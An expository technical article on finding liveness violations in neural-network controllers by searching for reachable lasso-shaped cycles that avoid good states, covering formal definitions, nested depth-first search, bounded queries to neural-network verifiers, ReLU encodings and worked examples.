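# Detecting liveness violations in learned controllers as reachable cycles that avoid good states

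## What does it mean for a learned controller to fail to make progress?

A learned controller is a neural network that operates a machine or software by repeatedly taking in a description of the current situation and putting out an action. Engineers train such networks, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), to drive robots, pace Internet traffic or dock spacecraft. A controller can fail by doing harm or by running forever without finishing its job. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, show a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, that turns right, then left, then right again instead of driving to its target. Its controller always responds to the same input with the same action, and each pair of turns brings back the same input, so the robot will alternate forever and never reach the target.

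Finding such failures, or proving that a controller has none, draws on two fields. Model checking treats a system as a graph of states and searches it for forbidden behaviour. Neural-network verification proves facts about what a network can output.

### The controller and its loop

The Turtlebot's controller is a feedforward network, meaning that numbers pass through it in one direction, layer by layer. Its nine inputs are seven distance readings from laser sensors, the angle to the target and the distance to the target. Two hidden layers of 16 neurons each follow. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces a negative number with zero. The three output neurons represent the possible actions: forward, left and right. Once training has fixed the weights, the network is an ordinary mathematical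 function.

Networks this small are common in the field. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) lists controllers for networking, databases and compilers that have between 20 and roughly 1,500 neurons. Their inputs are a few quantities that an engineer chose, so they have less to compute than a network that starts from camera pixels.

Whether a controller makes progress depends on both the network and the system it controls, because each action changes the state and the new state becomes the network's next input. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, write this closed loop as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) with u_t = π(x_t). The controller π picks the action u_t in state x_t, and the function f, which encodes the physics, gives the next state. Their system is a spacecraft that has to dock with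 another, and its state consists of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity.

Often the environment's response to an action isn't known exactly. When the Turtlebot turns right by 30 degrees, six of its seven distance readings carry over, shifted by one sensor, because the sensors are also 30 degrees apart. The seventh reading is new and depends on what is in that direction. A relation handles this better than a function because it allows a state to have many successors, even when the network is deterministic. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes a system by a set S of states, a set I of initial states, and a transition relation T. A state is a possible input to the network. T(x, x') is true when the network, given x, picks an action to which the environment can respond by producing x' in one step.

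A run is then a sequence of states x1, x2, x3, ... that starts in an initial state (I(x1) holds) and follows the transition relation (T(xi, xi+1) holds at every step). The choice of I determines which starting states a guarantee covers. One of the systems that Amir, Schapira and Katz study is Aurora, a neural network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. They count every state of Aurora as initial because they think such a controller should recover from any starting point. A designer who trusts the robot to start in the middle of an empty room could choose a much smaller I, but would get a weaker guarantee.

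### Two kinds of requirement

Finally, the predicate G(x) is true when x is a good state, one in which the desired event has happened. In the docking problem, G(x) holds when the spacecraft is inside a square with 0.7-metre sides centred on its partner. A liveness property requires every infinite run to reach a good state. Some tasks also require good states to keep recurring. Aurora, for example, should raise its sending rate repeatedly for as long as the network is in excellent condition. A run violates the first requirement if it never reaches a good state, and the second if it stops reaching good states after some point.

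Safety properties, by contrast, forbid certain events. A collision violates a safety property, and so does Aurora slowing down when no data is being lost and delays are minimal.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. It treats a property as the set of infinite state sequences that are acceptable. A property is a safety property if every unacceptable sequence has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For a robot that must not collide, the sequence up to the collision is such a beginning. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some infinite continuation β such that α followed by β is acceptable. If a robot must reach a target and has swung left and right ten thousand times, a continuation in which it sets off for the target on the next step and reaches it would still be acceptable.

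A finite recording can prove a safety violation but not, by itself, a liveness violation, because only an infinite run can break a liveness requirement.

The words "by itself" are needed because Alpern and Schneider's β ranges over all sequences of states, including ones the robot could never produce. *Life, Death, and the Critical Transition*, by Killian, Anderson and colleagues, describes a search for liveness bugs in distributed software. It distinguishes transient states, from which some execution still leads to a good state, from dead states, from which none does. The alternating Turtlebot is in a dead state, which its past positions establish only when combined with the transition relation. Using a lasso, a finite path that returns to a state it has already visited, to detect a liveness violation relies on this combination.

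A run can also violate liveness without entering a dead state. Killian and colleagues give the example of a job scheduler that should balance the load between two servers and keeps picking the same one. It could restore the balance at any moment but never does. The run as a whole violates liveness, so checking whether recovery is still possible from each state would miss the violation.

Most real tasks combine safety and liveness requirements. The docking spacecraft must reach its partner and stay under a speed limit that drops as it gets closer. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so an engineer can always split a mixed requirement and treat the two parts separately.

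One common way around the difficulty is to set a deadline. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for closed-loop systems on a set of benchmarks. Several require a system to reach a goal region, always within a fixed time, such as 5 seconds for a cart with a rotating weight or 10 seconds for a simple model of a car. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, such a requirement is a safety property, because once a run has missed the deadline, nothing that happens later can satisfy the requirement. The deadline makes the requirement easier to check, but it also changes what is checked, because a car that arrives after 11 seconds fails in the same way as one that circles forever.

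### What a verifier answers

A neural-network verifier takes a network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, and checks whether P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold for some input x. By convention, Q describes unwanted behaviour. If such an input exists, the verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) and gives the input as a counterexample. If none exists, it returns UNSAT, which proves that the unwanted behaviour cannot occur for any input that meets P.

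A toy network from Eliyahu and colleagues shows both answers. It has two inputs, a and b. The first hidden layer computes

- h1 = ReLU(a + 2b + 1)
- h2 = ReLU(−5a + b + 2)

In both queries below h2 comes out as zero, so its outgoing connection contributes nothing and the rest of the network reduces to

- g1 = ReLU(−2·h1 + 1)
- g2 = ReLU(3·h1 − 3)
- output = g1 − 2·g2

Suppose the designer wants the output to be positive for every input. P then places no restriction on a and b, and Q is the negation of the desired property, output ≤ 0. The verifier can return SAT with the input a = 1, b = 1. For this input, the first layer gives h1 = 4 and h2 = 0, the second gives g1 = 0 and g2 = 9, and the output is −18.

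Now let P restrict a to [1, 2] and b to [0, 1], and let Q be output > 0. Within this box, −5a + b + 2 is at most −2, so h2 is always zero. The sum a + 2b + 1 is at least 2, so h1 is at least 2. Then −2·h1 + 1 is at most −3, which makes g1 zero, and g2 is at least 3. The output is therefore never above −6, and the answer is UNSAT. This proof covers every input in the box. Testing a million sampled inputs would also give only negative outputs, but it would not rule out a positive output at an untested input.

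Papers differ in notation. Mandal and colleagues use Q for the desired behaviour and ask the solver for an input x that satisfies P(x) and not Q(N(x)), which is an equivalent query.

In practice, a tool may also stop without finding either answer. Answering such queries for ReLU networks is an NP-complete problem, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives every problem a time limit and awards 10 points for a correct SAT or UNSAT answer, 0 for a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. A SAT answer is easy to audit, since the organisers can run the network on the returned input and check the output. But computers round their arithmetic, so an input close to the boundary of Q can pass in one program and fail in another. The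 2026 rules accept an output that misses by up to 0.0001, but do not let such a borderline case overturn another tool's UNSAT answer.

A query of this form concerns a single decision of the network. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification, the most mature branch of the subject, and contrast it with multi-step verification, which follows the closed loop over time. Their example of a step-wise question is whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead can ever choose to go forward. There P describes the sensor readings near an obstacle, and Q is true when the network chooses "forward". A step-wise query would not expose the alternating Turtlebot, because turning right is sensible in one state and turning left is sensible in another. The fault is in the combination of these decisions, so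 a query must cover several of them to find it.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

The obvious alternative is to test the controller by running it many times and watching what it does. This takes little effort and finds real faults, but it leaves two gaps.

One reason testing can miss these failures is that it covers only some situations. Amir, Corsi and colleagues kept only controllers that had succeeded at least 96% of the time during training, so all of them were good by the usual measure. But success in one situation is weak evidence of success in a similar one. When they put an obstacle 30 degrees to the left of the alternating Turtlebot and changed almost nothing else, the robot broke out of its loop and drove to the target. A tester who tried only the second arrangement would have seen a working robot. Eliyahu and colleagues note that tests can expose flaws but cannot establish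 their absence.

The other gap is specific to liveness, and better coverage would not close it. Every test stops after finitely many steps. Gymnasium, a software library for reinforcement learning, has separate labels for the two ways a training episode can end. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide*, an episode is "terminated" when the agent completes or fails its task, and "truncated" when it reaches a time or step limit. The truncated episodes are the interesting ones for a liveness property, but a tester cannot classify them because the robot may have been either stuck or slow.

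Testers of ordinary software have long faced this problem. They usually count the steps since the program last made progress and report a bug when the count passes a threshold. Microsoft's *Find liveness bugs effectively*, a manual page for the testing tool Coyote, says that generating infinite executions is "not really possible in practice" and recommends a rule of this kind. It also shows how hard it is to guess what counts as a long run. In its example, a program that controls a coffee machine, the user first expects runs of about 200 steps. The tool finds no bugs, but 95% of the runs exceed 200 steps, and the longest finishes after 1,066. When the user raises the expectation to 1,000 steps, 27.5% of the runs still exceed it, and one takes 2,411.

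Waiting longer before raising an alarm helps, up to a point. Killian and colleagues let their test runs continue at random for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps first, and by publication none of their alarms had turned out to be false. They still called the results suspected violations and had a person confirm each one. In *Lasso Detection using Partial-State Caching*, Mudduluru, Deligiannis and colleagues explain that a low threshold causes slow runs to be reported as stuck, while a high one produces enormous traces that are hard to understand because nothing in them shows where the program stopped making progress.

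## Why can a finite path prove that something never happens?

If a run returns to a state it has already visited, a tester no longer has to guess whether it is stuck or slow. The system can repeat what it did between the two visits forever, so if it reached no good state between them, it can avoid good states forever.

### A controller that overshoots

The argument is easiest to follow on a system small enough to check by hand. A point moves along a line between −1 and 1, and a controller should bring it close to zero. The state is the position x. At each step the controller picks a displacement u, and the next position is x' = x + u. The controller computes

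u = clip(−2x, −1, 1)

where clip replaces any value below −1 with −1 and any value above 1 with 1. This is a small neural network with two hidden ReLU neurons, because the same function equals

u = ReLU(1 − 2x) − ReLU(−2x − 1) − 1

At x = −0.3, for example, the two neurons output 1.6 and 0, so u = 1.6 − 0 − 1 = 0.6, which is −2x. A state is good if |x| < 0.1, and the point starts between 0.65 and 0.75.

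The controller always pushes towards zero, but usually too hard. When x is between −0.5 and 0.5, the next position is x − 2x = −x, so the point lands on the other side of zero at the same distance. Further out, the clipping limits the push to 1. A run from 0.7 goes like this:

| State | Position x | Displacement u | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.3 |
| x2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
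| x3 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| x4 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The fourth position is the same as the second, so the point keeps alternating between −0.3 and 0.3. Every starting point s between 0.65 and 0.75 leads to a similar cycle. The point moves to s − 1, then to 1 − s, then back to s − 1, and these positions are all at least 0.25 away from zero.

### The lasso

A lasso is a finite path x1, ..., xk that starts in an initial state, follows the transition relation, and ends in a state it has visited before, so that xk = xj for some j < k. The states before xj are the stem, and the path from xj to xk is the loop, which has k − j steps. In the example, k = 4 and j = 2, so the stem is the single position 0.7, and the loop goes from −0.3 to 0.3 and back in two steps. A stem can be empty, and a loop can have one step, as when a robot stands still.

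If no state on a lasso is good, we can build an infinite run y0, y1, … that never visits a good state by following the path to xk and then repeating xj+1, …, xk forever. In symbols, yi = xi for i ≤ k, and yi = yi−(k−j) for i > k.

This sequence is a legal run. It starts in x1, which is an initial state. Every step within the original path follows the transition relation by assumption, and so does the step from xk to xj+1, because T(xj, xj+1) holds and xk is the same state as xj. The infinite run visits only states from the original path, none of which is good, so it violates the liveness property.

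The argument could fail at the step from xk to xj+1, which assumes that T depends only on the current state. If a robot's battery level affects how far it moves, the battery level has to be part of the state. Otherwise the robot could return to the "same" state with less charge and move a different distance.

The proof shows that the system can repeat the loop. In the example it must, because every position has exactly one successor. Where a state has several successors, repeating the loop is only one possibility. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with two computer processes that share a resource. Either the system is idle or one of the processes is using the resource. From the idle state either process may go next, and afterwards the system returns to idle. Suppose the first process must eventually get its turn. The path "idle, second process,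 idle" is a lasso that violates this requirement. The scheduler doesn't have to choose the second process every time, but the model allows it to, and a liveness property has to hold on every run.

Given the states of a lasso, a reader can easily check that the first is initial, that each of the k − 1 steps is a valid transition, that no state is good, and that the last state matches an earlier one.

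Software verifiers use the same kind of evidence, though often the state does not repeat exactly. *SV-LIB 1.0* (Beyer, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) defines a standard format in which verification tools exchange programs and results. A liveness violation in this format consists of a concrete stem and a description of the loop. In one example, a faulty program loops forever and adds 1 to a variable on each pass, so its full state never repeats. The evidence must then include conditions on the variables, and a checker has to prove that the program returns to the head of the loop with those conditions still true. When the state does repeat exactly, the checker can compare two states instead.

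Papers count the length of a lasso differently. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues write the repeated state once and require a step from the last state back to an earlier one. In *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (2006), Biere, Heljanko and colleagues write it twice, as in the definition above, but they count steps, whereas k here is the number of states. The lasso from 0.7 has three states by the first convention, three steps by the second, and k = 4 here.

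### Does every failure contain a lasso?

In a system with finitely many states, every infinite run that never meets a good state begins with a lasso that has no good state. If m of the system's states are not good, the first m + 1 states of such a run all come from those m, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two of them are equal. Cutting the run off at the second of the two leaves a lasso of at most m + 1 states. In the example of the shared resource, only two states are not good (idle, and the second process using the resource), so any violation must show up as a lasso of at most three states. The lasso "idle, second process, idle" has exactly three.

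A violating run need not become periodic. If a third process joined the other two, the scheduler could choose between the second and the third according to the binary digits of π, and the sequence would never repeat regularly. But the system would still pass through the idle state twice early on, and the path up to the second visit is a lasso. So whenever a violating run exists, there is also one that becomes periodic. This is why Biere, Heljanko and colleagues can restrict the search in finite systems to lasso-shaped paths without missing any violations, and they do so for a much larger class of properties than the ones here.

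The pigeonhole argument fails when there are infinitely many states, because a run can then avoid the good states without visiting the same state twice. The soundness proof doesn't depend on the number of states, so a lasso that avoids good states is a violation in any system. But the absence of such lassos proves the liveness property only when the system has finitely many states.

### "At least once" and "again and again"

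The proofs so far cover the requirement that a good state occurs at least once. If good states must instead recur forever, a run violates the requirement if it contains only finitely many of them.

A lasso violates "at least once" only if neither its stem nor its loop contains a good state. To violate "again and again", it needs only a loop without good states, because the infinite run goes through the stem once and so visits any good states there only finitely often.

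The overshooting controller fails both requirements, but any run that meets one also meets the other, because a point within 0.1 of zero moves from x to −x and so stays within 0.1 of zero forever. The requirements differ if the designer instead calls a position good when it is above 0.6. The path 0.7, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3 then starts in a good state, so it satisfies "at least once", as does every other run that starts between 0.65 and 0.75. But the point never gets above 0.6 again, so the path violates "again and again".

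The pigeonhole proof needs one change when good states must occur again and again. The argument now starts after the violating run's last good state, or at the beginning if the run has none. Two of the first m + 1 states from there must be equal, and the path between them is a loop without a good state. Everything before the loop becomes the stem.

A modeller can also turn "at least once" into "infinitely often" by making every good state lead only back to itself. A run that reaches a good state then stays there, so it visits good states infinitely often exactly when it visits one at all. Beyer and colleagues describe this construction for programs that must terminate. They imagine a step at the end of the program that does nothing and loops back to itself, and require the program to visit that point infinitely often.

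If every state is a possible initial state, the "again and again" requirement is violated exactly when the "at least once" requirement is. Suppose a lasso's loop avoids good states but its stem doesn't. Since xj is itself an initial state, the run can start there without the stem, which gives a lasso with no good states. So a violation of "again and again" yields a violation of "at least once". The converse holds because a run with no good states doesn't visit them infinitely often. In the modified example, if the point could start anywhere between −1 and 1, then −0.3, 0.3, −0.3 would be a lasso that violates both requirements.

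This matters because the two papers on whiRL, a tool that searches for such failures in learned controllers, define liveness differently. Eliyahu and colleagues, who introduced whiRL, require the system to reach a good state at least once, so every state on a violating path, including the stem, must be non-good. Their informal description, that the system can "enter an infinite loop in which good states are never reached", fits either requirement. Amir, Schapira and Katz, who built whiRL 2.0, require the system to reach good states again and again, so every infinite run must contain infinitely many of them. The change has no effect for Aurora because both papers treat every state as initial. For a controller with a restricted set of initial states, a search based on the older definition can miss a system that reaches a good state once and then never again.

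### Searching a finite graph

When the states are few enough to list, a program can look for lassos directly. The usual method builds on depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes and then backs up to the last state with an untried successor. The search marks each state it visits, so it never explores one twice, and it keeps its current path on a stack.

Finding a cycle through a particular kind of state takes more work. Searching separately from each such state to see whether it can reach itself could mean exploring the whole graph once for every state in it. Courcoubetis, Vardi and colleagues showed in *Memory Efficient Algorithms for the Verification of Temporal Properties* that two searches are enough. Their method, now known as nested depth-first search, takes a graph, a start state and a set of designated states, and determines whether some designated state is reachable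 both from the start and from itself.

The first search lists the reachable designated states in the order in which it backs out of them after exploring everything beyond. The second search goes through this list and looks for a path from each designated state back to itself. It keeps its marks on explored states as it moves down the list, so it skips any state it explored for an earlier entry.

Skipping states could hide a cycle, but the order of the list prevents this. Let f be the first state on the list that lies on a cycle, and suppose the search from some earlier entry e has already marked part of that cycle. Then a path leads from e to f. Since the first search finished with e before f, it must still have been exploring some state p on that path when it arrived at e. So p leads to e and e leads to p, which means e lies on a cycle. This contradicts the choice of f as the first such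 state on the list. Therefore no earlier search can have marked any of f's cycle, and the search from f will find it.

Schwoon and Esparza (2005) report in *A Note on On-the-Fly Verification Algorithms* that the running time grows in proportion to the number of states plus the number of transitions, and that the search needs only two extra bits of memory per state. If the second search starts as soon as the first finishes with a designated state, the lasso can be read from the two stacks, since one holds the stem and the other holds the loop.

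To apply this to "again and again", a model checker makes two copies of the graph. The first has all the states, and the second has only the non-good ones. A run starts in the first copy and may cross into the second at any time, but it cannot cross back. The designated states are those in the second copy, so a run that visits them infinitely often eventually stops visiting good states. The second copy is needed because, if the model checker designated every non-good state in the original graph, the search would also accept loops that contain both good and non-good states.

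No run can cross back, so every cycle lies within one copy, and its states are either all designated or all undesignated. Schwoon and Esparza prove that for graphs of this kind the second search is unnecessary. A single depth-first search finds a bad cycle when it meets a transition from a designated state back to a state on its stack. *Comparison of Algorithms for Checking Emptiness on Buechi Automata* (2009) notes that the simpler search also saves work by computing each state's successors only once. Eliyahu and colleagues name nested depth-first search as the standard method for finite systems, but the two requirements here need only the simpler search.

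A checker can get the same result without the copies. For "again and again", it collects all the states reachable from an initial state, deletes the good ones, and looks for a cycle among the rest. For "at least once", it deletes the good states first, then collects the states that are still reachable and looks for a cycle among those. Only the first check finds cycles that can be reached only by passing through a good state.

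Neither version works for a controller with real-valued inputs. Eliyahu and colleagues define the state space of such a system as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the network's inputs, which contains infinitely many states. Depth-first search needs a list of each state's successors. Aurora's state records recent measurements of network traffic, and the newest measurement can take infinitely many values, so its successors can't be listed.

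The overshooting controller gives each position a single successor, and a search from the first starting point, 0.7, finds the lasso in three steps. With a correct controller, the search would have to be repeated for every initial position between 0.65 and 0.75, and it would never finish.

Rounding the inputs to a grid makes the graph finite but still far too large. Aurora has 30 inputs, so even ten values for each would give 10^30 states. Early model checkers that enumerated states one by one could handle a few million, according to Biere, Cimatti and colleagues. Later methods that represent whole sets of states by formulas reached about 10^20 on some systems. Rounding can also create cycles that don't exist. If a point moves towards zero by 0.001 per step, it would appear to stand still on a grid with a spacing of 0.1, and the search would report a one-step loop.

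Eliyahu and colleagues therefore treat x1, ..., xk as unknowns and use a neural-network verifier to search for values that satisfy the definition of a lasso, instead of enumerating states.

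## How is the search for a cycle written as a single bounded query?

Eliyahu and colleagues put the definition of a lasso into one formula. After choosing a bound k, they look for states x1, ..., xk that meet four conditions at once:

- I(x1)
- T(xi, xi+1) for every i from 1 to k − 1
- not G(xi) for every i from 1 to k
- xk = xi for at least one i from 1 to k − 1

Each condition excludes paths that don't show a liveness violation. Without the first, the solver could start from any state and return an unreachable cycle. For example, the overshooting controller from the previous section can also alternate between 0.2 and −0.2, but no run that starts between 0.65 and 0.75 reaches those states.

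The second condition restricts the path to steps that the controller and its environment can take together. Where the environment allows more than one outcome, the solver chooses which one occurs. For example, when the Turtlebot turns right, its seventh distance reading is a free variable, so the solver may pick any value that helps keep the robot stuck.

The third condition excludes paths on which the good event happens. The fourth requires the path to return to an earlier state, so a robot that is merely slow doesn't count as stuck.

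The third condition fits the "at least once" requirement. For "again and again", it should apply only to states in the loop, which depend on where the loop starts. Biere and colleagues encode this compactly in their 2006 paper. They give each possible starting point a true-or-false variable and allow at most one to be true. If the variable for xj is true, xj must equal xk. A second set of variables marks every state from there on as part of the loop, and "not G" applies only to marked states. The formula grows in proportion to k, whereas a separate list of conditions for each possible starting point would grow with the square of k.

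A query with bound k also covers shorter lassos. If x1, ..., xk is a lasso with xk = xj, adding xk+1 = xj+1 gives a lasso with one more state, because the system can continue around the loop. An UNSAT answer at k = 10 therefore rules out every lasso of ten states or fewer. Eliyahu and colleagues still recommend starting with a small k and raising it as time permits, since large queries take a lot of computation.

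### Two ways to close the loop

Biere and colleagues use the older convention in their 2003 survey, writing the repeated state only once. In the notation used here, the fourth condition then becomes "T(xk, xi) for at least one i from 1 to k".

The two versions differ by one in k. If a path of k states meets the older condition with a transition from xk back to xj, adding xk+1 = xj gives a path of k + 1 states that ends in a repeated state. The added state is not good, because xj isn't. Conversely, if a path of k + 1 states ends with xk+1 = xj, its last step is a transition from xk to xj, so the first k states meet the older condition.

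Some papers also number the states from zero, which shifts k again. The lasso 0.7, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3 shows the effect:

| Source | How the loop closes | States written down | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliyahu and colleagues, formula | xk = xj | 0.7, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3 | 4 |
| Biere and colleagues, 2006 | last state equals an earlier one, numbered from 0 | 0.7, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3 | 3 |
| Biere and colleagues, 2003 | transition back to an earlier state, numbered from 0 | 0.7, −0.3, 0.3 | 2 |

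Just after the formula in the whiRL paper, Eliyahu and colleagues remark that xj is also a successor of xk, which is inconsistent with the formula. In the formula, xk is the same state as xj, and its successor is xj+1. The remark would be right under the older convention.

A more confusing slip concerns k. In the formula, k is the number of states, so k = 2 allows only a loop of one step. But Eliyahu and colleagues describe using the method on Aurora to find "cycles of length 2", in which two observations alternate. Such a loop has two steps and needs k = 3 in the formula. They report the results by k, so a result for k = 2 could refer to a loop of one or two steps. Amir and colleagues, presenting whiRL 2.0, describe k as a number of steps.

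### Copying the network

A neural-network verifier checks a network N against a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. A path of k states involves k decisions, so whiRL combines k copies of the controller, all with the same weights, into one large network. This network has k times as many inputs as the controller, and each group of inputs represents one state of the path.

The user supplies the trained network, lower and upper bounds for each input, the predicates I and G, the relation T, and k. whiRL then builds the query and passes it to Marabou, an existing verifier. P contains the initial condition and the links between consecutive states, and Q requires that no state is good. The equality that closes the cycle concerns only inputs, so it fits into P.

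The next state depends on the action, so the inputs of copy i + 1 depend on the output of copy i. To express these links, P has to constrain outputs as well as inputs, which an ordinary verification query doesn't need. Marabou and many other verifiers allow this.

Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate the links with their toy network, which has inputs a and b and gives the output −18 when both are 1. They place it in a system where the environment raises both inputs when the output is positive and lowers them otherwise. Both inputs stay between −1 and 1 and change by at most 1/2 per step. If yi is the output of copy i, the links for the first input are:

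- if yi > 0, then ai ≤ ai+1 ≤ ai + 1/2
- if yi ≤ 0, then ai − 1/2 ≤ ai+1 ≤ ai

The second input has the same links. With k = 3, the combined network has six inputs and three outputs. Eliyahu and colleagues use it for a safety query, which checks whether any output can reach 10, but the links also work for liveness. Suppose the output must eventually be positive. Then k = 2 is enough for a violation, with a = 1, b = 1 and an output of −18 in both states. The links allow the state to repeat because a change of "at most 1/2" can be zero. If the real environment always changes the inputs, the modeller has to add a minimum change to T.

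A liveness query does not need the last copy of the network, because the path has only k − 1 steps and no later state depends on what the controller does in xk. The output for xk matters only if G refers to it, and it is the same as the output for the earlier state that xk equals. The older convention's path is one state shorter, but its last state needs its own transition, so it saves no network copies.

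### Turning ReLUs into linear constraints

Weighted sums are linear, so the only part of a ReLU network that needs special treatment is the ReLU itself. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a neuron and y = ReLU(z) its output. Suppose z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. Then y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when some δ satisfies

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ U·δ
- y ≤ z − L·(1 − δ)
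- δ = 0 or δ = 1

These constraints reduce to y = z with z ≥ 0 if δ = 1, and to y = 0 with z ≤ 0 if δ = 0. Each neuron therefore needs a few linear constraints and one binary variable. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) writes the relationship between y and z more briefly as y = δz. That equation isn't linear because it multiplies two unknowns, but the bounds L and U make it possible to avoid the product.

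The overshooting controller has two neurons, with z1 = 1 − 2x and z2 = −2x − 1. The position x lies between −1 and 1, so z1 lies between −1 and 3, and z2 between −3 and 1. The two binary choices have four combinations:

| δ1 | δ2 | Where it applies | Displacement u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x ≤ −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | −2x |
| 0 | 0 | x ≥ 0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | nowhere | – |

The last combination would need x to be at least 0.5 and at most −0.5.

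Once a solver has fixed every choice in a query, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and linear programming can determine whether they have a solution. The difficulty is that with n neurons and k copies there can be 2^(kn) combinations of choices. Aurora's network has 48 neurons, so at k = 10 the combined network has 480. Solvers avoid checking most combinations by fixing choices one at a time and abandoning a partial assignment as soon as its constraints contradict each other.

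Hosseini and colleagues reduce the work further by first computing rough bounds on what each neuron can receive. If z cannot be negative, they replace ReLU(z) with z, and if it cannot be positive, they replace it with 0. In the running example this removes every binary choice. The bounds settle the sign of every number that a neuron receives, so the whole path follows from x1:

- x2 = x1 − 1
- x3 = −x2 = 1 − x1
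- x4 = −x3 = x1 − 1

None of these positions is good, so only the closing equality is left to check.

At k = 2 the query requires x2 = x1, or x1 − 1 = x1, which is impossible, so the answer is UNSAT. At k = 3 it requires either x3 = x1, which holds only if x1 = 0.5, or x3 = x2, which holds only if x1 = 1. Neither value is an allowed start, so the answer is again UNSAT. At k = 4 the equality x4 = x2 holds for every allowed start, so the answer is SAT, and the solver may return the states 0.7, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3.

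### Why I, T and G must be piecewise linear

Fixing the binary choices helps only if the rest of the query is linear. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore recommend that I, T and G contain only linear or piecewise-linear constraints, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A condition is piecewise linear if it splits into finitely many cases, each described by linear equations and inequalities. The closing condition is piecewise linear because it joins the possible equalities with "or", and each equality is a set of linear equations.

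Many conditions on a controller have this form. The Turtlebot turns right if the output for "right" is larger than the other two, which can be written as two linear inequalities. Turning on the spot is also linear, since most distance readings move over by one sensor and the angle to the target changes by 30 degrees. Driving forward is not linear, because the new angle and distance to the target depend on the old ones through trigonometric functions. The goal region of the docking spacecraft is a square, so four linear inequalities describe it. A circular region would require squaring the coordinates, which is not linear.

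When a system doesn't fit the query, the modeller has to change the system or narrow the situations studied. Aurora's original network used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network. The new network earned similar rewards, but their results about cycles apply only to it, not to the original. Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the resolution of streamed video, takes recent download times and speeds as inputs. These depend on each other non-linearly, so Eliyahu and colleagues studied only situations in which one of the two is fixed. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in their simulated environments with piecewise-linear approximations.

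### When the state is a window of recent observations

For some controllers, the structure of the state makes the query considerably smaller. Aurora's 30 inputs are the last ten observations of the network traffic, each with three numbers. At every step the oldest observation drops out, the others shift by one place, and a new one enters. If o1, o2, o3, ... are the successive observations, then xi consists of oi, ..., oi+9.

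Neighbouring states share nine of their ten observations. A path of k states therefore involves k + 9 different observations, or 3(k + 9) unknown numbers instead of 30k. For k = 4, that is 39 unknowns instead of 120.

A closed loop saves more. Suppose the loop has p steps, so that xj+p = xj. Comparing the two windows entry by entry gives oi+p = oi for every i from j to j + 9. The observations repeat with period p, and p of them determine the whole loop. Eliyahu and colleagues use this pattern in their search. For a loop of two steps, the windows are

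- a, b, a, b, a, b, a, b, a, b
- b, a, b, a, b, a, b, a, b, a

where a and b are two unknown observations. A loop of three steps works in the same way, although ten is not a multiple of three. The first window is a, b, c, a, b, c, a, b, c, a, and the next one begins with b.

In a loop of one step, all ten observations are the same, so the query has three unknown numbers and evaluates the network once. For example, if Aurora must eventually raise its sending rate, the verifier looks for an observation that describes excellent conditions and for which the network, given ten copies of it, doesn't raise the rate. This query about a single decision can expose a liveness violation, provided that the environment can produce the same observation again. The query needs no stem because every state of Aurora is initial. With fewer initial states, it would also have to include the steps that lead into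 the loop.

### Both ends of the loop must lie on one path

The closing equality compares two states of the same path. A similar test that compares states from different paths can report failures that don't exist.

Hosseini and colleagues study controllers with memory, such as recurrent neural networks, which carry numbers over from one decision to the next. A state therefore includes both the environment's state and the memory's contents, and both must repeat for a cycle. They correctly define a lasso as a path that has the same state at two different times, but their Algorithm 3 checks a different condition. It computes the set P0 of initial states that are not good, then the set P1 of their non-good successors, then P2, and so on. If Pt shares any state with an earlier set, the algorithm reports a lasso.

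A simple system shows why this is wrong. Let a number x start anywhere between 0 and 1 and grow by 0.5 at each step, and call a state good when x is at least 10. Every run reaches a good state within 20 steps, and no run returns to a previous value. But P0 is the interval from 0 to 1, and P1 is the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. They overlap, so the algorithm reports a violation after one step. For example, 0.75 belongs to both sets because one run starts there and another reaches it one step after starting at 0.25.

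Hosseini and colleagues make the same mistake in the proof that accompanies the algorithm. They take a state in both Pt and an earlier set Ps, and conclude that a single path visits it at time s and again at time t. The overlap guarantees only that some path visits the state at time s and some path, possibly a different one, visits it at time t. The longer version of the paper that they put online has the same algorithm and proof.

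The error can only cause false violations, because a genuine lasso always makes the sets overlap. If the sets don't overlap up to some time, no lasso exists up to then. An overlap proves that a lasso exists if there is only one initial state and every state has only one successor, since there is then only one path and each set contains at most one state. If every state is initial, however, the test reports a violation as soon as any non-good state has a non-good successor. Aurora would fail this test whenever it took two steps to respond.

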